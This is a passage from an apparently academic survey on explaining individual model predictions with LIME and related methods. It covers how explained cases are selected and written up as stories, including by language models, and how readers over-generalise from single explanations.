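The guarantee concerns the coverage score and takes the weights as given. E was chosen because of region, whose weight was only 0.04. A weight that small may well disappear in a rerun, and without it, E would have added no more than C. Averaging several runs before building the matrix is sensible, but it adds to the computation, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) already describes as a major challenge, since SP-LIME needs an explanation for every instance in the pool. Ribeiro and colleagues reported ten minutes per image, and at that rate a single run over 1,000 images would take about a week. They also left open how to compare superpixels between different images, so the procedure suits texts and tables better.

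Each explanation also needs to list only a few features. If every explanation includes all the features, as with the five-feature models in the Dublin births study, the first instance chosen covers them all and the remaining choices are arbitrary. Treating each range of values as a separate column would avoid this, because "age under 30" and "age over 41" would then count as different features.

### Covering features without representing people

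Suppose the bank adds 95 more applicants whose explanations all list job and debt, as A's does. Now 97 of the 100 explanations contain the same two features. SP-LIME would still choose one of those 97 and then E, because a second applicant of the common type would add no new features. A reader could not tell from the two stories that one stands for 97 people and the other for one. The bank can easily correct this by stating how many explanations share each chosen applicant's features.

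SP-LIME can also overlook whole groups of people. The matrix holds absolute weights, so it does not distinguish a feature that raises the prediction from one that lowers it. In the earlier example, where a second job helped only applicants with a mortgage, one applicant with or without a mortgage would cover "second job", and SP-LIME would not need to show one of the other kind. SP-LIME can also miss a problem confined to a small group, because features found in few explanations have low importance.

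*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) tested how varied the selected cases are, using a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston. For sets of four cases, it measured the average distance from each case to its nearest neighbour in the set:

| Selection method | Spread of feature values | Spread of predictions | Spread of feature importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.75 | 3.87 | 0.60 |
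| Submodular pick | 3.20 | 4.38 | 0.63 |
| Centres of regions | 3.80 | 8.69 | 0.68 |

Submodular pick gave slightly more varied explanations than random selection, as intended, but the cases themselves were more alike. The third method, the paper's own, divides the data into regions and picks the case at the centre of each. The comparison used one dataset and four cases per set, so the differences are only suggestive. A set of cases chosen to be far apart will also contain too many extremes to be representative.

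### Evidence that selection changes what people find

Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular and random pick in three experiments, and submodular pick did better in all of them.

The first experiment used simulated users. The researchers added ten artificial features to book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a model could use it to predict the class. In the test data, each feature appeared equally often in both classes, so it was useless. The researchers trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user saw B explanations from each forest, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Across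 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest most often. Its lead over random pick was largest when the user saw only a few explanations, as readers of a published paper usually do.

This user recognised every artificial feature, so the experiment measured only whether the selected cases showed those features. The second experiment used real people, recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They had to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original newsgroup messages, and the other on a version with many of the misleading words removed.

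| | Original classifier | Cleaned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-back newsgroup messages | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on new religious web pages | 57.3% | 69.0% |

Participants had to choose the better of two classifiers, and the one with the higher test accuracy was the worse one. Each participant saw explanations of six documents, with six words in each, and there were 100 participants in each condition. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 89% chose the better classifier when the documents were selected by submodular pick, compared with 75% for random pick. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 24 percentage points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

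In the third experiment, participants looked at ten explanations from the worse classifier and marked words it should not use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier and passed it on to new participants, for three rounds. Those who saw submodular picks removed an average of 200 words, compared with 157 for random picks, and their classifiers ended up more accurate on the new web pages.

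The task in all three experiments suits SP-LIME, because the faults were features that the model should not have used, they affected many predictions, and people could recognise them by name. The results are good evidence for using submodular pick to search for suspicious features. They are much weaker evidence for using it to choose patients for a case narrative, where the model may give a sensible feature the wrong weight or work badly for a group of people. Random pick also did fairly well, with three-quarters of participants choosing correctly after six documents.

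### What to disclose

Readers can judge a set of cases only if they know how it was chosen. The writer should therefore state the selection rule before presenting the cases, in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For example, the rule could be "the correctly classified patient nearest the median predicted risk for the whole class" rather than "representative cases", which is too vague. The writer should also say whether the rule was fixed before anyone read the explanations, because trying five rules and keeping the one that gives the best stories is an indirect way of hand-picking cases.

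The pool of candidate cases matters as much as the rule for choosing among them. Researchers should state whether the pool came from the training or the test data, how many cases it contained, and what they excluded. If it contains only correct predictions, they should report the number of omitted errors alongside the cases. Checks for stability and local fit also tend to remove people for whom the model behaves in a complicated way, so the remaining cases make the model look simpler than it is.

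The last item is the number of explanations the researcher examined. Two sensible cases are fairly good evidence if the researcher examined only those two, but almost none if they came from 20. For the invented bank, a full disclosure might take four sentences: "The test set held 500 applicants, and the model was wrong about 90 of them. We drew 40 applicants at random and explained the prediction for each. Eight explanations had unstable weights, and we set them aside. From the other 32, we drew one correct prediction and one error at random, and we show both."

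## Turning the weights into a written case

After choosing the cases, the researcher has to turn each list of weights into sentences. For the loan applicant in the earlier example, LIME gave low debt a weight of 0.49 and a steady job a weight of 0.39, and the bank's model estimated her chance of repaying at 0.90. Even a short account of these numbers needs verbs and an order, and both can add claims that are not in the list.

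### What prose adds to the list

| Addition | Example | Support from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | "Low debt counted for more than her job." | Yes, if the order holds in repeated runs |
| Sequence | "The model first noticed her low debt, and her job then settled the matter." | None |
| Reason | "With little debt, she has money left for repayments." | None |
| Causal verb about the model | "Her low debt raised the prediction." | Yes, as an average over altered copies of her record |
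| Causal verb about the world | "Her low debt made her more likely to repay." | None |
| Intention | "She has been careful with money." | None |
| Completeness | "Her debt and her job explain the prediction." | Only if the list omits nothing important |

A sentence may be true even if the weights don't support it. Low debt probably does leave people more money for repayments, but that claim comes from the writer's knowledge of borrowing and would have sounded just as plausible beside a weight of 0.05. The easiest addition to miss is the implication that the explanation is complete, because no particular word states it. A sentence about low debt alone would read like the whole explanation, although the applicant's job also mattered.

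Published stories contain the same additions. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) includes one about a student whom a model predicted would fail mathematics. In the story, the student's extra classes and short journey to school "hint at an effort to improve academically", but a short journey isn't evidence of effort. Human writers also supply reasons. *Care coordination and patient safety outcome* reports that LIME linked suicidal ideation to lower predicted 30-day mortality, and suggests that these patients probably receive intensive monitoring. They might instead be younger than other patients, and the weights don't show which explanation is right.

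Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that a list of features shows what influenced a prediction but not why. They recommend writing explanations as stories, with a beginning, middle and end and explicit causes and effects. One of their measures gives higher scores for phrases such as "as a result" and "therefore", but counting such phrases doesn't show whether a stated cause is supported by the weights or invented.

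Their own examples illustrate the danger. Several programs wrote up the same prediction, in which a model classed a 22-year-old renter as a good credit risk, from the same SHAP values, including −0.12 for age and −0.04 for renting. In one version, her youth raised the risk. In another, her youth lowered it and renting raised it, although the two values have the same sign. That version also ended with the loan amount tipping the prediction towards higher risk, even though the model had predicted a good one. A third version added that "responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers", a general claim drawn from one applicant.

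### Three heart operations

Mauricio, Cárdenas-Grandez and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Survival in Pediatric Congenital Cardiac Surgery Using Machine Learning*, trained a model to predict whether a child would survive heart surgery. The data covered 565 patients, and the model used ten features, five of them recorded during the operation. They then used LIME to write up the cases of three boys: a correctly predicted death, a correctly predicted survival and a false alarm.

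The table gives some of the weights in percentage points, with a plus sign for survival and a minus sign for death. Clamp time is how long the surgeon closed off the aorta, the body's main artery.

| | 6-day-old, died | 28-day-old, survived | 23-day-old, survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | Death, 100% | Survival, 96% | Death, 93% |
| Body weight | 1.4 kg, −21 | 3.65 kg, +13 | 2.57 kg, −21 |
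| Heart pump used | −9 | +19 | −9 |
| Time on bypass | 157 min, −7 | 67 min, +15 | 172 min, −9 |
| Clamp time | 67 min, −4 | 35 min, −14 | 110 min, +13 |
| Sum of all plus weights | 10 | 63 | 28 |
| Sum of all minus weights | 65 | 36 | 54 |

Mauricio and colleagues called the explanations of the two correct predictions "overwhelmingly convincing" because the weights supported the actual outcomes. But the weights and the intercept add up to the surrogate's prediction, so if the surrogate fits well, the weights for a confident prediction will nearly always support that prediction. They did so for the false alarm too. If the 23-day-old had died, his low body weight and long bypass would have seemed an equally convincing explanation.

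The prose also follows medical expectation where the weights don't. The write-up lists the 6-day-old's "prolonged" clamp time of 67 minutes among the reasons for his death, yet 110 minutes counted towards survival for the 23-day-old, and 35 minutes counted towards death for the 28-day-old. Use of the heart pump is a reason for death in two stories and the main reason for survival in the other. A reader of only one story would not notice these inconsistencies. The model may treat the pump differently in different patients, but the difference could also arise because LIME changes columns separately. This can produce a copy with no pump and 157 minutes on bypass, which probably describes an impossible operation.

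From the three cases, Mauricio and colleagues suggested that a low ratio could warn of a wrong prediction. They calculated it by subtracting the smaller sum of weights from the larger and dividing by the smaller, which gave 5.5 and 1.5 for the correct predictions and 0.9 for the error. The 1.5 is for the 28-day-old, but they calculated it from a sum of 25 points towards death, which omits the 11 points for his age. With the sums in the table, his ratio is 0.75, so by this measure his correct prediction looks more doubtful than the false alarm. Even with the original figures, the one error among three cases would have the lowest ratio a third of the time by chance. The test set had only four errors, too few to establish such a rule.

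The model's accuracy is also in doubt. Mauricio and colleagues copied the records of the 77 children who died until they had 462, before setting aside the test data. With about six copies of each record, nearly every death in the test set would also have been in the training data. The model's perfect score on the 44 test deaths is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

The researchers then altered six values for another child who died, until the model's prediction changed from 100% death to 99% survival. They concluded that the method could reverse a prognosis. One change was to delay surgery "until 12 months of age", but the model records age in days, so the 12 they entered meant 12 days. Another shortened the clamp time from 106 to 80 minutes, although LIME had assigned the 106 minutes 14.6 points towards survival. The exercise changed only the model's output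 and did not test whether these steps would have saved the child.

The three cases show that LIME can produce a readable list for this model, and that a wrong prediction can have a sensible-looking one. They can't show that the lists are stable or faithful, because the study reports neither repeated runs nor the surrogate's fit. They also don't show that surgeons find the explanations convincing, because the researchers made that judgment themselves.

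### Stories written by language models

Large language models can now write such stories in seconds. Most of the research uses SHAP values, but the task is much the same with LIME weights. Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the data and of SHAP, the prediction, whether it was correct, and a table of feature values and SHAP values. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about the most important features. In their printed example, the story describes a rejected loan applicant as living in his own house, but the table lists him as renting.

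Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a way to count such errors. A second language model reads the story and extracts each feature's stated value, direction and rank, and a program compares these with the original table. For each of the three,

accuracy = correct statements / features for which the story makes a statement

If a story gives the right direction for both of the loan applicant's features but wrongly ranks her job first, it scores 100% for direction and 0% for rank, because swapping two features counts as two errors. Seven of the 60 stories the researchers wrote themselves also had a wrong or unclear rank or direction.

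These scores measure agreement with the table, so a story can be faithful to a bad explanation. They also ignore reasons that the story adds. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extract these separately as "assumptions" and tried scoring them by perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity can flag an odd reason, but not a false one that sounds ordinary.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens applied this kind of scoring to five language models in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026). Each model wrote stories for 400 people with unfavourable predictions about credit, employment or education, using the three features with the largest SHAP values.

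| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If errors on the three features were independent, about 4% of the stories by claude-sonnet-4-6 would give the wrong direction for at least one of them, compared with 64% of those by gpt-4o-mini. The more expensive models did better, so the strongest current ones may make even fewer errors.

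In 86% of the cases where a story got a feature's direction wrong, it presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. One to five years of work experience counted in every employee's favour, yet gpt-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing, which left nothing in the list to explain the prediction of failure. For these students, two of the models produced stories with invented reasons, such as having "faced challenges in the past" for students who had never failed a class.

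Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had found the same tendency by reversing every sign in the table before giving it to the language model. A faithful story would have repeated the reversed directions. Instead, the stories gave 15% to 31% of the directions as they had been before the reversal, depending on the language model, when ordinary errors would account for about 4%. This is a serious fault in case narratives because it can hide an odd weight, such as a large one for a patient's ID number, that would have revealed a faulty model.

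Improving the style of the stories can make them less accurate. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built one program to write the stories and another to grade them. Without sample stories, the writer scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for style. One handwritten sample raised style to 3.6 and lowered accuracy to 3.3, though adding machine-written samples that had passed the grader raised accuracy to 3.8. The writer can also copy errors from the samples. One sample explains a student's prediction partly by saying that "male students tend to be more likely to fail", which no explanation of a single prediction could establish.

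The grader agreed with human labels for accuracy on 48 of 50 test stories, but it wrongly failed some others. It probably marked phrases such as "the larger file size" as inaccurate because it had no information about typical sizes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) reports that feedback on values, directions and ranks made stories more faithful, with faithfulness reaching 100% in one setup. Adding feedback on coherence improved the language but made the stories less faithful, so it makes sense to check the facts after any polishing.

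### Preference and understanding

In surveys by Martens and colleagues, members of the public found the stories convincing in 93% of cases and data scientists in 78%. The public saw the features and the story but not the SHAP values, so they could judge only whether the story was plausible. The data scientists did see the values, and five of them objected that the stories made assumptions. One called this "postulating beyond the facts".

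A further survey tested understanding. Sixty-eight people answered questions about credit decisions, using a story for some and a SHAP plot for others:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary | 84% | 34% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 68% | 62% |

The difference on the last task could easily be due to chance. The large gap on the first task partly reflects the format, since the stories had to end with a summary and the plots had none. The second task is better evidence that people understood more from the stories.

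In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, including LIME, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 points and of trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Participants rated their own understanding, and more trust is an improvement only when the prediction is trustworthy.

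*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stories help with decisions, using two language models as judges in place of human readers. One task was to estimate how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's past performance, the judges were right 42% of the time without a story and 39% with one. Stories did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. They did raise the judges' confidence, and a control experiment showed that the increase came from the presence of text, whatever its content. With unusual inputs, stories also made the judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. This is weak evidence about people, but it is compatible with the survey results, since a story can help someone read an explanation without helping them judge whether the prediction is right.

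### One case rewritten

A careless account of the loan applicant might read:

> She was approved because her debt is low, which matters most to lenders.

A better version, with an invented cut-off, sample and spread between runs, is:

> The bank's model gave this applicant a 0.90 probability of repaying, and the bank lends to anyone above 0.70. We used LIME to compare the model's predictions for altered copies of her record, counting copies close to the original most heavily. On average, copies that kept her low debt scored 0.49 higher than copies with high debt, and copies that kept her steady job scored 0.39 higher than copies without one. Over 50 runs, each of these two weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, and low debt always had the larger weight. Changing only her debt lowered the prediction to 0.30, and changing only her job lowered it to 0.40. To choose this case, we explained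 40 randomly drawn applicants, set aside eight with unstable weights, and drew her at random from the remaining applicants the model had predicted correctly. The model was wrong about 90 of the 500 applicants in the test set, and our next case is one of those errors.

"She was approved" conflates the model's prediction with the bank's decision. LIME explains only the predicted probability. If the bank raised its cut-off to 0.95, it would refuse her, but the weights would stay the same.

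Changing either feature would drop her prediction below 0.70, so she needed both, but "Because her debt is low" presents debt as the only cause. The rewrite gives the results of changing each feature alone because most readers will want to know what would have happened to her otherwise. The drops of 0.60 and 0.50 are larger than the LIME weights, which average over copies with and without the other feature.

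The writer has to cut the claim about lenders, since the list concerns one prediction by one bank's model. "Matters most" can then mean only that low debt had the larger weight in this case. The repeated runs support that, because the gap of 0.10 is about 3.5 times its standard error. If the weights varied by as much as 0.10 between runs, the writer should describe the two weights as similar.

Readers need to know the comparison to interpret the numbers. If they see only "Low debt added 0.49", they have to guess what the bank compared it with, and some will imagine an applicant with no debt or an average one. From the sentences about selection, readers learn that she was not chosen as the best story among 40, and that the model that predicted her case correctly was wrong 18% of the time.

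The rewrite is far longer than the original, which is acceptable in a paper but not in a letter to the applicant. A letter could say: "Our model put your chance of repaying at 0.90, and we lend above 0.70. With high debt it would have been 0.30, and without a steady job 0.40." This version leaves out LIME, and the bank can check all three probabilities by running the model three times.

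## What readers infer from one explained case

An accurate case narrative can still mislead readers about other cases. A doctor who reads that a high white cell count raised one woman's predicted risk may expect it to raise the next woman's too. This is anecdotal inference, drawing a general conclusion from one or a few cases that were not sampled to support it. Most research on anecdotal inference uses stories about people rather than explanations of models.

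### One vivid case

In 1980, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett tested whether people generalise from a single case even when they know it is unusual. Participants learned about one person who abused the welfare system. Some were told that this person was typical of welfare recipients, and others that the person was atypical. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a textbook summary of the study, the story made attitudes to welfare less positive in both conditions. The shift may be reasonable for people who thought the case was typical, since a typical case is some evidence about a group, but it is hard to defend for those who knew it was atypical.

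*When and why do people act on flawed science?* (Michal, Zhong and Shah, 2021) describes a similar result from Borgida and Nisbett. Undergraduates choosing courses followed the recommendations of a few other students, but not the average ratings from hundreds.

One explanation, from *Beware of samples!* (2000), is that people judge from whatever sample they happen to see and can't correct for how it came about. Memory may add to the problem, since *Stories, statistics, and memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2023) reports that people recall stories more easily than statistics. If this also applies to case narratives, a reader might remember one patient the heart disease model flagged correctly long after forgetting that 183 of its 253 alarms were false.

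### One patient against a trial of 1,000

In the first experiment of *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024), 431 people learned about vitamin B-12 injections as a treatment for chronic headaches. Some read only that the injections had been 87.3% effective in a 1,000-patient trial, which the researchers had invented. Others also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches continued after an injection. Her story added nothing to the statistics, because she had no side effects and the trial's failure rate already included patients like her.

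People who read about Jamie still rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to try them or give them to a child. A story in which the injections helped Jamie made no difference when it accompanied the statistics. A second experiment, also with 431 people, gave much the same results, although the effect on willingness to try the injections was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

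Participants may have assumed that the researchers would not mention Jamie unless she mattered. Line and colleagues reply that people would then have used the successful story too. This is not conclusive, because a success fits an 87.3% success rate and so has less room to change anyone's mind. Their last experiment is more persuasive. They gave 1,408 people real patients' negative accounts of HPV tests, epidurals or hormonal coils, followed by the kind of information leaflet clinics hand out. The negative accounts still affected people's decisions.

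If readers treat models the same way, one story about an error could outweigh one about a success. A researcher who prints one of each, for balance, might then make an accurate model look unreliable.

### When anecdotes have less influence

In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers and found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected them personally. When engagement was low, statistics were more persuasive. Readers are probably more engaged by a story about a newborn's heart operation than by one about a suspicious network connection. A doctor reading about someone else's patient is harder to classify, because the subject is health but the doctor is not at risk.

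Michal and colleagues found no significant effect of a single anecdote. They gave 87 students two invented news articles about flawed studies, one on exercising while learning a language and one on tidy classrooms. Each student read one article with an anecdote and one without. On a five-point scale, students were about equally likely to adopt the teaching method with the anecdote (3.62) and without it (3.60). They rated the studies as somewhat more persuasive with it (3.29 against 2.93). With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

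The students' prior beliefs mattered more. They rated the evidence for tidy classrooms lower than the evidence for exercise (2.60 against 3.29), yet were more likely to adopt tidy classrooms, apparently because the idea seemed more plausible. A LIME list that fits a doctor's medical expectations may be persuasive for the same reason, even when the evidence that it describes the model is poor.

People can sometimes discount an unusual case. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports three studies that asked some participants to recall an instance of an event and others to recall an atypical instance. Both groups recalled equally atypical instances, but only the first group went on to make extreme forecasts of how they would feel about future events. The second group had looked for an unusual case and knew it was one. In the welfare study, by contrast, someone else supplied both the case and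 the label. Readers may discount a case more readily if they understand how it was chosen, but none of these studies tested this directly.

### The word "not" and unclear coverage

Readers of a case narrative have to work out which other cases its explanation of the model applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in 2016, call this the problem of "unclear coverage" in *Anchors* (2018). Their example is a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might then expect "not" to help other reviews, but it has no such effect in a review that calls a film "not good". LIME's explanations of both reviews are locally accurate, but readers can't tell from either one where it stops applying. Knowing the kernel width would hardly help, because people can't calculate in their heads how far a new review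 is from the old one.

Ribeiro and colleagues' alternative is an if-then rule called an anchor. In the film example, the rule is that if a review contains both "not" and "bad", the model predicts "positive". Two quantities describe a rule:

precision = share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the instance

coverage = share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule

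A rule counts as an anchor if, with high probability, its precision is at least 95%. The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding each of the instance's features as a condition. It queries the model on copies that satisfy each candidate rule, keeps the ten most precise candidates and tries to extend them. It returns the anchor with the largest coverage among those it finds.

The loan applicant with a steady job and low debt shows the difference from LIME. Her predicted probability stays above the bank's cut-off only if she keeps both. If the four combinations are equally common among the copies, the possible rules are:

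| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 50% | 50% |
| Steady job | 50% | 50% |
| Steady job and low debt | 100% | 25% |

Only the last rule is an anchor. LIME's weights of 0.49 for low debt and 0.39 for the job are correct averages, but a reader who concluded from them that low debt was enough for a loan would be wrong for half of the low-debt copies.

### Predicting the model's next answer

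Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME and anchor explanations on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students had to predict what three models would output for new cases. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, another predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested, and the third answered questions about two pictures. Each student used LIME for one of the first two models and anchors for the other, then used LIME for one picture and anchors for the other. The researchers asked the students to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

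The table gives the results before any explanation and after one. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Task | Explanation | Cases predicted | Correct among those | Confident errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 36% |
| | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 28% |
| | Anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Rearrest | None | 63.5% | 83.1% | 11% |
| | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 1% |
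| | Anchor | 24.6% | 97.8% | 1% |
| First picture | None | 39.8% | 61.5% | 15% |
| | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 30% |
| | Anchor | 31.9% | 93.0% | 2% |
| Second picture | None | 30.8% | 68.4% | 10% |
| | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 13% |
| | Anchor | 27.3% | 98.9% | 0% |

Over-generalisation was clearest with the first picture. After seeing one LIME explanation, students made predictions for nearly twice as many questions but got a smaller share of them right, so their confident errors doubled. With anchors, students made few errors, largely because they recognised when the rule did not apply and declined to predict.

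Because of this caution, students with anchors correctly predicted fewer cases overall on the income task, 43% compared with about 61% for students with LIME. On the rearrest task, LIME was just as precise as anchors, and students used it for more than twice as many cases. Anchors are therefore better when a wrong belief about the model would be harmful, but not necessarily when someone needs a best guess for every case.

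After a second explanation, precision with LIME rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on income, slightly above the 87.4% for anchors, and fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on rearrest, where anchors had 95.8%. Each figure comes from only about 13 students, so chance probably explains much of the change. The consistently high precision with anchors after one explanation is better evidence than any single comparison. Students also took less time with anchors (13 seconds per income prediction, against 28.5 with LIME), and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

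A simulation in the same paper shows how little one explanation covers. Across nine combinations of dataset and model, the average anchor applied to 1% to 29% of test cases. For one model that predicted rearrest, an explanation of a random case covered about 5% of cases, while ten anchors picked to cover as many cases as possible reached about 50%. Simulated users who applied LIME explanations to every new case were right 66% to 81% of the time.

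Anchors become unwieldy for borderline cases. One man had a 0.57 predicted probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and marital status. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a LIME list may be more informative for such a case. Readers can also mistake a rule about the model for a rule about people. In one anchor, the model predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The researchers took this as a sign that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. A reader could instead take it as a finding about black men, and the experiment did not test for that mistake.

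### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. Their 200 participants, mostly with little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them, so the correct answer to the other was always "cannot infer".

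One of the explanations was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. Readers could tell from it whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when it settled the statement | Correct when it did not |
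|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions for two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Changes that would reverse the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are estimated from the study's regression coefficients. With the importance chart, people were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three answers. They probably supplied the missing information from what they already believed about weight and diabetes. Those who misread the chart were also more confident than those who recognised its limits. People over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best more than they did the others.

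Xuan and colleagues used only simple models and explanations that described them exactly, so inaccurate explanations cannot account for these mistakes. Checks on stability and local fidelity would not have prevented them. But they tested each kind of explanation on only one pair of topics, and some of the differences may reflect how hard the particular statements were.

The importance chart also differs from a LIME list because it describes the whole model, and readers wrongly applied it to individuals. With LIME, the risk is that readers draw conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions, as people did in an experiment by Chromik and colleagues that Xuan and colleagues cite. A LIME list does give each feature a sign, but with the default quartile ranges, that sign does not show whether a higher body mass index would raise the prediction.

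Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe another confusion, between why a system refused someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. They write that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating the two. Their position paper draws on the researchers' experience, not an experiment.

The 2026 experiments by Truss and colleagues and by Lukassen and colleagues do not settle whether readers over-generalise. Truss and colleagues relied on people's ratings of their own understanding, which can be high even when people have misread an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues used language models as judges.

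### Huskies, wolves and snow

Explanations of single predictions can also lead people to a correct general conclusion. The best-known example comes from the original LIME paper of 2016. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten new predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky.

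The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations of the same ten photographs, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

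The number of students who mentioned snow rose by 13, which is very unlikely to be chance, even in so small a group. The statistical evidence for the fall in trust is weaker, but the change was in the right direction. In the study where people chose between two text classifiers, participants also used explanations to spot cues that made no sense.

The students' inference was sound because the researchers knew the answer independently of LIME. They had built the flaw into the training photographs and checked the classifier on 60 further images. It predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. With an ordinary model, a highlighted patch of snow would only suggest that the model relies on snow, and someone would still have to check it on further images.

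The students had other advantages over the reader of a typical case narrative. They saw ten cases, including both revealing errors, and had been trained to look for misleading patterns. Nearly half had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

### Presentations that reduce over-generalisation

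Stating where an explanation applies has the most direct support, because the anchors experiment tested what people predicted for new cases. The evidence is promising but comes from 26 students with relevant training. A writer can add such a statement to a LIME explanation. For example, after checking the rule on enough applicants, the bank could write next to the loan applicant's weights that its model approves applicants like her only if they have both a steady job and low debt.

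Showing frequencies next to a story also helps, but it does not cancel the story's effect. In their third experiment, with 1,539 people, Line and colleagues added a picture of 100 small figures, coloured to show how many patients the injections would help. For readers of Jamie's story, they circled one figure to show that she was part of the trial. In their regression, Jamie's story of failed treatment lowered the injections' rated effectiveness by 1.49 and the picture raised it by 1.02. The picture had the same effect whether or not people had read the story, so it seems to have made the success rate more convincing without making people discount Jamie. This is good evidence about medical decisions but only indirect evidence about models. For the heart disease model, a similar picture could show 100 flagged patients, 72 of them without the disease.

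Adding an opposite story is less reliable. In Line and colleagues' second experiment, some people read about one patient the injections had helped and one they had not. The good outcome did not consistently offset the bad one. Printing a correct prediction next to an error still shows readers that both occur, but they need the counts to know how often.

Another approach is to change how people read. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes a study of accounting decisions in which encouraging a more "scientific" outlook or asking for counterarguments reduced some of the influence of anecdotes. In a paper, researchers could ask readers to think of a patient for whom the explanation would not hold. It is uncertain whether this works outside accounting or with explanations of models.

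Labelling a case "illustrative" or "atypical" has the weakest support, since people in the welfare study generalised from the case despite the label. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits and adding other explanations that fill the gaps, but they tested neither remedy. A specific warning, such as "These weights do not show what the model would predict if her white cell count rose," may work better than a label because readers can see which mistake to avoid.

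## From single explanations to claims about the model

In the Dublin births study, one woman's white cell count of 8.2 raised the risk that Model 2 predicted for her. A reader could conclude that a count in that range sometimes raises the model's prediction, that it always does, or that it does so for a certain share of women, perhaps 80%. These are an existence claim, a universal claim and a frequency claim. One faithful explanation bears on each of them differently:

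| Claim about the model | If the one case fits | If the one case does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| A count in this range sometimes raises the prediction | Established | Still open |
| It always raises the prediction | Still open | Refuted |
| It raises the prediction for 80% of women | Still open | Still open |

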